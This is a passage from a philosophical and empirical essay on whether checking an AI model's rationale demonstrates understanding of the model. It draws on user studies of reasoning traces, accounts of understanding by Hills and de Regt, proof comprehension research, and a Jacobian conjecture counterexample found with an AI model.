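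Using a model grader instead of people also leaves out the human time and effort that the timed test was designed to measure. A grader can estimate whether a trace is easy to follow, but its running time does not measure how long a person would take to check it or when they would give up. Kirchner and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can substitute for people, because training against a small verifier made solutions easier for people to check. Their result covers only one kind of problem, and they established it by having people check solutions.

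### Ratings, training value and performance

People are much less comfortable with DeepSeek-R1's traces than the automated grader's legibility score of 99.2% suggests. In Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, 100 people rated traces for questions about overlapping events. Each person saw five examples of one type: R1's own traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or short correct traces assembled by an algorithm.

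On a five-point scale, people rated their ability to follow each step without confusion at 3.46 for R1's traces and 4.84 for the algorithm's. They rated the mental demand at 4.65 for R1's traces and 2.31 for the algorithm's. Yet when the researchers trained four smaller models on each type of trace, R1's traces, which people found hardest to read, gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The algorithm's traces were among the worst.

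The experiment compared traces as training data for other models, so it does not show that making a model's traces more readable would lower its own accuracy. R1's traces were also wordier, which could explain both why they were useful for training and why they were taxing to read. Bhambri and colleagues still make a reasonable case for writing separate explanations for users.

People gave the algorithm's traces 4.86 for helping them understand why the model acted as it did, but this high rating did not mean that the traces described the model. The same was true of the one-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested.

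Better ratings also do not mean that people check rationales better. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompted a model to write its reasoning for users, without training it. Each step stated its goal, premises and result, and users could click to see which earlier steps it relied on. The model solved school mathematics problems as accurately as with ordinary step-by-step prompting, but wrote about three times as much.

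In the user study, 80 people each judged two right and two wrong solutions. When they rejected a solution, they could explain the mistake and have the model try again.

| Measure | Written for users | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
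| Wrong solutions corrected, among those people | 36% | 60% |

Schröppel reports significantly higher ratings for ease of use and usefulness, but no significant difference in judgment or correction. The evidence on usefulness is weak because Schröppel tested the ratings only for an improvement. Testing for a difference in either direction, as Schröppel did for performance, would give a p-value of about 0.09 for usefulness.

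Performance was better with the ordinary steps on every measure. The samples are too small to show that the new format made people worse at checking, but there is no sign that it helped. The extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of clearer steps.

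## Whether checking a rationale shows understanding

Premise 4, that using a rationale well amounts to understanding the model, fails if the rationale misdescribes the model. If the rules on the screen are the ones the model runs, someone who checks meals against them quickly and correctly is using an accurate description of the model. Whether that person understands the model still depends on what understanding requires.

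Philosophers usually treat understanding as more than knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) notes that a person can know that it is raining while knowing very little else about rain, but understanding means seeing how things are connected. Someone who understands why a cup spilled connects the spill with the knee that knocked the table. Philosophers also widely agree that someone can have a correct explanation without understanding it, for example by memorising it. They usually explain this by saying that the person lacks the ability to reason with the explanation.

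The encyclopedia also describes John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle. A map of Manhattan is normally a vehicle, and the streets are the object. Here, the rationale is the vehicle and the model is the object. The alien experiments tested how well people understand the rationale, whereas premise 4 is about understanding the model.

### Six abilities

In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills analyses what it takes to understand why something is so. Let *p* be the fact to explain and *q* the reason for it. In the alien's lunch example, *p* is that the model recommends fruit and grains, and *q* is that it is the weekend and the alien is coughing (the model treats coughing as a sign of wind). To understand why *p*, in Hills's analysis, a person must correctly believe that *q* is the reason and have six abilities, which she calls "cognitive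 control".

| Ability | For the alien's lunch | Does a consistency check exercise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | See how the two rules lead to fruit and grains | Yes |
| Explain why *p* in one's own words | Tell the cook why the alien is getting bread | No |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | Work out the meal from "weekend, coughing" | Partly, since the meal is already on the screen |
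| Draw the right conclusion in a similar case | Work out the meal for an alien who is checking the news | No |
| Given *p*, supply the reason *q* | Say what led the model to recommend fruit and grains | No, since the rationale supplies the reason |
| Supply the reason in a similar case | Say what led the model to a different meal | No |

Lage and colleagues suspect that people check a meal by first working out what the rules recommend. If so, a consistency check uses the full ability to conclude *p* from *q*. The counterfactual questions also use part of the ability to handle a similar case. None of the alien experiments required people to explain a recommendation in their own words or to find the reason for one.

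The checks did not test the belief that *q* is the reason either, since people can apply a rule without believing it.

Hills's standard may be too demanding. Some philosophers argue that understanding requires no abilities beyond those involved in knowing a correct explanation. On that view, a person could understand the recommendation without being able to do everything in the table. But a consistency check still wouldn't demonstrate understanding, because the person has to know that the rationale is correct, and someone doing the check takes it as given.

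### Seeing consequences without calculating

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt offers a different test. According to a review of his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, without solving an equation.

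De Regt presents this as one way for a theory to be intelligible, so failing the test does not prove a lack of understanding. The result also depends on who is using the theory. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), De Regt and Dieks argue that whether a theory is intelligible depends on context and can change over time.

Someone who passed de Regt's test for the alien's two rules would see at once that the rules never lead to fruit on a weekday, and that a healthy alien with no interest in the news never gets fruit at all. A consistency check requires almost the opposite skill of working through a single case exactly. A person could check a hundred meals correctly without noticing that fruit appears only at weekends.

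De Regt partly agrees with premise 1, because he defines intelligibility by the qualities of a theory that make it easier to use. But by "use" he means constructing explanations of phenomena, which takes much more skill and judgment than checking a finished explanation.

The two accounts also differ on unfaithful rationales. For Hills, a person who is wrong about the reason does not understand why the model gave its output. De Regt says that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is internally consistent. The reviewer objects that a just-so story could meet these conditions. Rules invented afterwards to fit a model's outputs would be such a story, and under de Regt's account they might provide some understanding of the model. That could be enough for a caterer who only wants to know how much fruit to buy.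 A defendant who wants to contest a risk score needs the model's actual reasons, so Hills's account suits that case better.

### A clerk with meaningless symbols

The difference between checking and understanding is easier to see if every word in the alien's rationale is replaced with a symbol:

- K or M means W
- D and W means F and G

The input is "D, K" and the output is "f2, g5". A dictionary lists f2 under F and g5 under G. A clerk who has never heard of the alien finds K in the first rule and writes down W. The clerk then finds D and W in the second rule, looks up the two outputs in the dictionary and accepts them. With practice, the clerk could be as fast and accurate as anyone, without knowing that the output is a meal, that W has to do with the weather, or that there is a model.

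The clerk's case resembles John Searle's Chinese room (1980), in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating characters and produces sensible replies. Searle was arguing about whether computers understand language. The clerk's case supports the narrower conclusion that someone can get a perfect score on a consistency check without understanding what the rationale is about.

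The clerk does understand something. The clerk can see why the rules allow f2 and g5, and could work out what the rules imply for "D, M". If the model consists only of these rules, it contains no information about what wind is either, so the clerk arguably knows everything about how it works. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to confirm that the software applies its rules correctly.

Most people who ask for a model's reasons want to relate them to something outside the model. A reader of the original rules can notice that coughing is a strange sign of wind and suspect that the system learned a coincidence in its data. The clerk can't notice this, and couldn't tell a cook or a doctor when to distrust the recommendation.

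The alien experiments resembled this thought experiment by design. Lage and colleagues excluded prior knowledge and discouraged participants from generalising between aliens, and an invented drug name such as "Aerove" is not very different from "f2". Results were similar for meals and medicines, which would be expected if participants were mainly matching symbols, but also if they followed the meaning in both versions.

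#### Whether the control isolates part of understanding

A defender can reply that the experiments removed outside knowledge to isolate one component of understanding. Reading tests similarly have children read made-up words such as "blick" aloud. These words have no meaning to understand, but turning letters into sounds is part of reading and is worth measuring separately from vocabulary.

There is a good defence of the experiments by Narayanan and colleagues. They started with a simple task partly to work out how to design such studies. Following an explanation is also on Hills's list of what understanding involves, so the experiments did isolate a part of understanding.

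The reply does not support premise 4, because the premise is about understanding as a whole. To infer overall understanding from one component, researchers would need to show that people who are good at following a rationale are usually good at the other components too. They could do this by testing the same people on both. The alien experiments could not include such a test because every question used a new alien, so there was no lasting set of tastes for participants to understand.

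Checking could also improve while the other components of understanding stay the same. If software highlighted every word in the rules that matched the input, both the clerk and a thoughtful reader would probably check faster, but neither would learn more about the model.

### An expert who checks slowly

Someone can understand a model well and still be slow to check its outputs. Suppose an analyst has built a formula that predicts apartment prices from 200 features. The analyst knows that floor area and the number of bathrooms matter most, that the formula overprices apartments with too many bathrooms, and that it is unreliable in neighbourhoods with few past sales. But to confirm a single price, the analyst has to multiply and add 200 numbers, which could take half an hour. A clerk who practises this arithmetic every day would finish sooner and make fewer mistakes.

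A timed check would rank the clerk above the analyst, even though the analyst can explain the formula, apply it to new cases and say roughly what it will do without calculating, which are the abilities Hills and de Regt look for. Experts may also be slow because they think about things the experimenter did not ask about. A doctor who reads a rule saying that coughing means wind might stop to wonder whether it contains a misprint, and the experimenter would count the delay as difficulty.

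Speed is therefore not necessary for understanding, but accuracy is harder to dismiss. If the analyst had a calculator and unlimited time and still could not tell whether a price followed from the formula, that would be a good reason to doubt that the analyst understood it.

The form of a rationale affects whether someone can check it. De Regt's criterion requires a theory to be intelligible in at least one of its representations. Someone might understand a model through a diagram but be unable to check the same model written in a notation they never learned. Failing to check a rationale therefore shows that a person cannot follow that rationale, but they may still understand the model.

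### Following a proof and grasping its idea

People can check a mathematical proof without understanding it. A student may confirm that each line follows from earlier lines and still have no idea why the theorem is true or how anyone thought of the proof.

Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, turned this difference into a test. Their model has seven parts. Three concern particular statements in the proof:

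- what the terms and statements mean
- what role each statement plays, such as assumption or conclusion, and what type of proof it belongs to
- what justifies each claim

The other four concern the proof as a whole:

- summarising its main ideas
- dividing it into parts and saying how they fit together
- applying its method to another problem
- illustrating it with an example

A consistency check is most like the questions about what justifies each claim in a proof. A reader could answer all of those correctly and still fail to summarise the proof or use its method elsewhere. The same kinds of question would work for a rationale. For example, an experimenter could ask for a one-sentence summary of the alien's rules, or for an example of an alien who would get no fruit.

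The way a proof is written may add to the problem. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) describe the concern that presenting a proof line by line hides its overall structure and makes its ideas seem mysterious. They tested a format that shows the structure more openly, but could not show that it improved comprehension. A sensible-looking layout for a model's rationale may likewise not help people grasp the whole.

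#### The Jacobian counterexample

A recent result shows how large the gap can be. The Jacobian conjecture was a well-known problem about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is not zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point, so two different points close enough to it never land in the same place. The conjecture was that a polynomial map whose determinant is never zero can be reversed everywhere.

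In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The counterexample maps three numbers to three numbers, and its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so it meets the conjecture's condition. But it sends three different points to the same point, so the input can't always be recovered from the output.

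Anyone can check this with patience. If the input is (*x*, *y*, *z*), the last of the three output numbers is:

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), this is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. At (0, 0, −1/4) it is also 0, because every term contains *x*. The other two outputs also agree, so the map sends both points to the same output. Checking the determinant takes longer but needs only routine algebra.

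In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the same day as the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified the map by computer, using the proof-checking program Isabelle. Like the clerk, a proof checker confirms each step by rule. Its approval is excellent evidence that the result is correct, but it does not explain why such a map exists.

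In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the verification extremely quick but wrote that the construction looked like "a massive miracle". The determinant of a map this complicated would normally contain many terms that vary from point to point. For the determinant to be constant, roughly 1,300 coefficients have to be zero, far more than anyone could adjust in the map itself. Tao wrote the piece to explain the example with as few miracles as possible.

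The explanation starts from multiplying a linear polynomial, which has one root, by a quadratic, which has two. Their product is a cubic with all three roots. Any of the three could have come from the linear factor, so once the scale of the factors is fixed, three different pairs give the same cubic, and the map sends three points to one.

However, if the two factors in a pair have no root in common, changing them slightly moves the roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root belongs to which factor. Multiplication can therefore be reversed near any such pair but not everywhere, as a counterexample requires. The remaining step is to show that three freely chosen numbers can describe a suitable collection of these pairs.

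Tao proves that last part by direct computation, and says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why it works. So even the digestion contains a step that its author can check but not fully explain. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, also gives a partial explanation. It identifies simple properties that account for which terms appear in the original formulas, but not for their coefficients. Tao's construction does produce coefficients, but only through the computation he can't fully explain.

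A reader of the digestion, unlike a reader of the formulas, can say why there are three points and not two, and can ask whether multiplying a linear polynomial by a cubic would give a similar map with four. The check alone was enough to know that the conjecture is false, but not to understand why. Understanding the mathematics is also different from understanding the model. Tao explains why the counterexample works, but not how Fable found it.

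### Feeling that one understands

People who check a rationale successfully may feel that they understand the model. Philosophers have long distrusted this feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Carl Hempel's worry that an answer can resolve someone's puzzlement without being scientifically adequate. De Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

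*The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Waytz, 2017) describes how most people say they understand how a refrigerator works but can offer little when asked for a detailed explanation. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this overconfidence in 2002. In their experiments, people rated how well they understood everyday devices, such as a zip or a flush toilet, and gave themselves lower ratings after trying to write a step-by-step explanation of how each one worked. The effect was stronger for devices than for procedures or the plots of films.

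Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people partly mistake what they can see in a device for what they know about it. A rationale could easily have the same effect. While the alien's rules are on the screen, a person can answer any question about them, and may not notice how little they would remember if the rules were taken away.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists, too, may overestimate how well they understand something, and that they could improve their explanatory practices in response.

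Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, whose abstract Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asked people about government policies. Explaining in detail how a policy would work reduced their illusion of understanding it, but listing reasons for supporting it did not. Checking a rationale requires neither, so a person who only checks rationales may never notice the gap in their understanding.

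#### Estimates of one's own performance

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested whether reading a language model's reasoning helps people judge their own performance. The 559 participants each solved ten logical reasoning problems like those in the American law school entrance exam, and had to consult an AI assistant at least once per problem. One group saw only the assistant's answer. Another saw a full reasoning trace and could then press a button for the answer. A third group saw a short summary of the reasoning and the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models were right only five times out of ten, so copying the assistant would give a score of 5.

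| Average | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the assistant, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Interest and enjoyment, from −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

People with the full trace solved significantly fewer problems than people with the summary or only the answer. People with the summary did about as well as those with only the answer, but trusted the assistant and enjoyed using it more. Every group overestimated its score by a wide margin. The overestimate was significantly larger with the full trace than with only the answer, and the summary group's overestimate did not differ significantly from either.

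Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people take a fluent and enjoyable interaction as a sign that they are doing well. In support, they found that people who enjoyed the assistant more also overestimated their scores more. But people's average estimates of their scores were almost identical, 7.92 with only the answer and 7.91 with the full trace. The overestimate was larger with the full trace because people scored lower, not because they thought they had done better.

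The reason the full-trace group did worse is uncertain. Their traces came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5. The models had the same overall score on the ten problems, but their errors and writing styles may have differed. Only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer. The comparison between the summary and answer-only groups is cleaner because both used GPT-5. The summary group had greater trust and enjoyment but performed no better.

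In all three groups, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. On a 100-point scale, they were only about 5 to 6 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and this gap did not differ significantly between the groups. Their estimates of their total scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores. People who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their own thinking overestimated their scores slightly more.

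The study is indirect evidence about understanding, because participants estimated how many problems they had solved, not how well they understood the assistant. Most of the overestimate also occurred when the screen showed no reasoning. But the results do show that people's sense of how well they are doing with an AI system can't replace a test of what they can do.

### Necessary, sufficient or evidence

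The slow analyst shows that understanding doesn't require quick checking, and the clerk shows that even quick, accurate checking isn't sufficient for it. Understanding does seem to require the ability to follow some accurate account of the model, given enough time and a familiar notation. Anyone without that ability would also lack most of the others on Hills's list.

Checking can still be evidence of understanding. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more often people who understand the model pass than people who don't:

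odds of understanding after a pass = odds before × P(pass if they understand) / P(pass if they do not)

Failing an easy set of checks can be more informative than passing it. Suppose, for example, that 95% of people who understand a model pass the checks, and so do 90% of those who only match words. If half of a group understands the model, passing raises the probability that a given member understands it from 50% to only 51%, while failing lowers it to 33%.

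Suppose the experimenter removes the rationale and asks people to explain the model in their own words. If 80% of those who understand the model succeed, compared with 10% of those who don't, a pass raises the probability that someone understands it from 50% to 89%. This test is better than checking the rationale because the clerk would fail it.

Counting all six of Hills's abilities as part of using a rationale well could save premise 4 by making it close to true by definition, at least for a faithful rationale. But a consistency check would then no longer show that someone uses a rationale well, and the argument would depend on premise 3, that people who find a rationale easy to check can also use it in other ways. The evidence for premise 3 is weakest for the most demanding abilities on Hills's list. Only about half of the people who predicted the wavy-line classifier well could state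 its rule, and readers who were good at finding errors in step-by-step solutions agreed little on which steps mattered.
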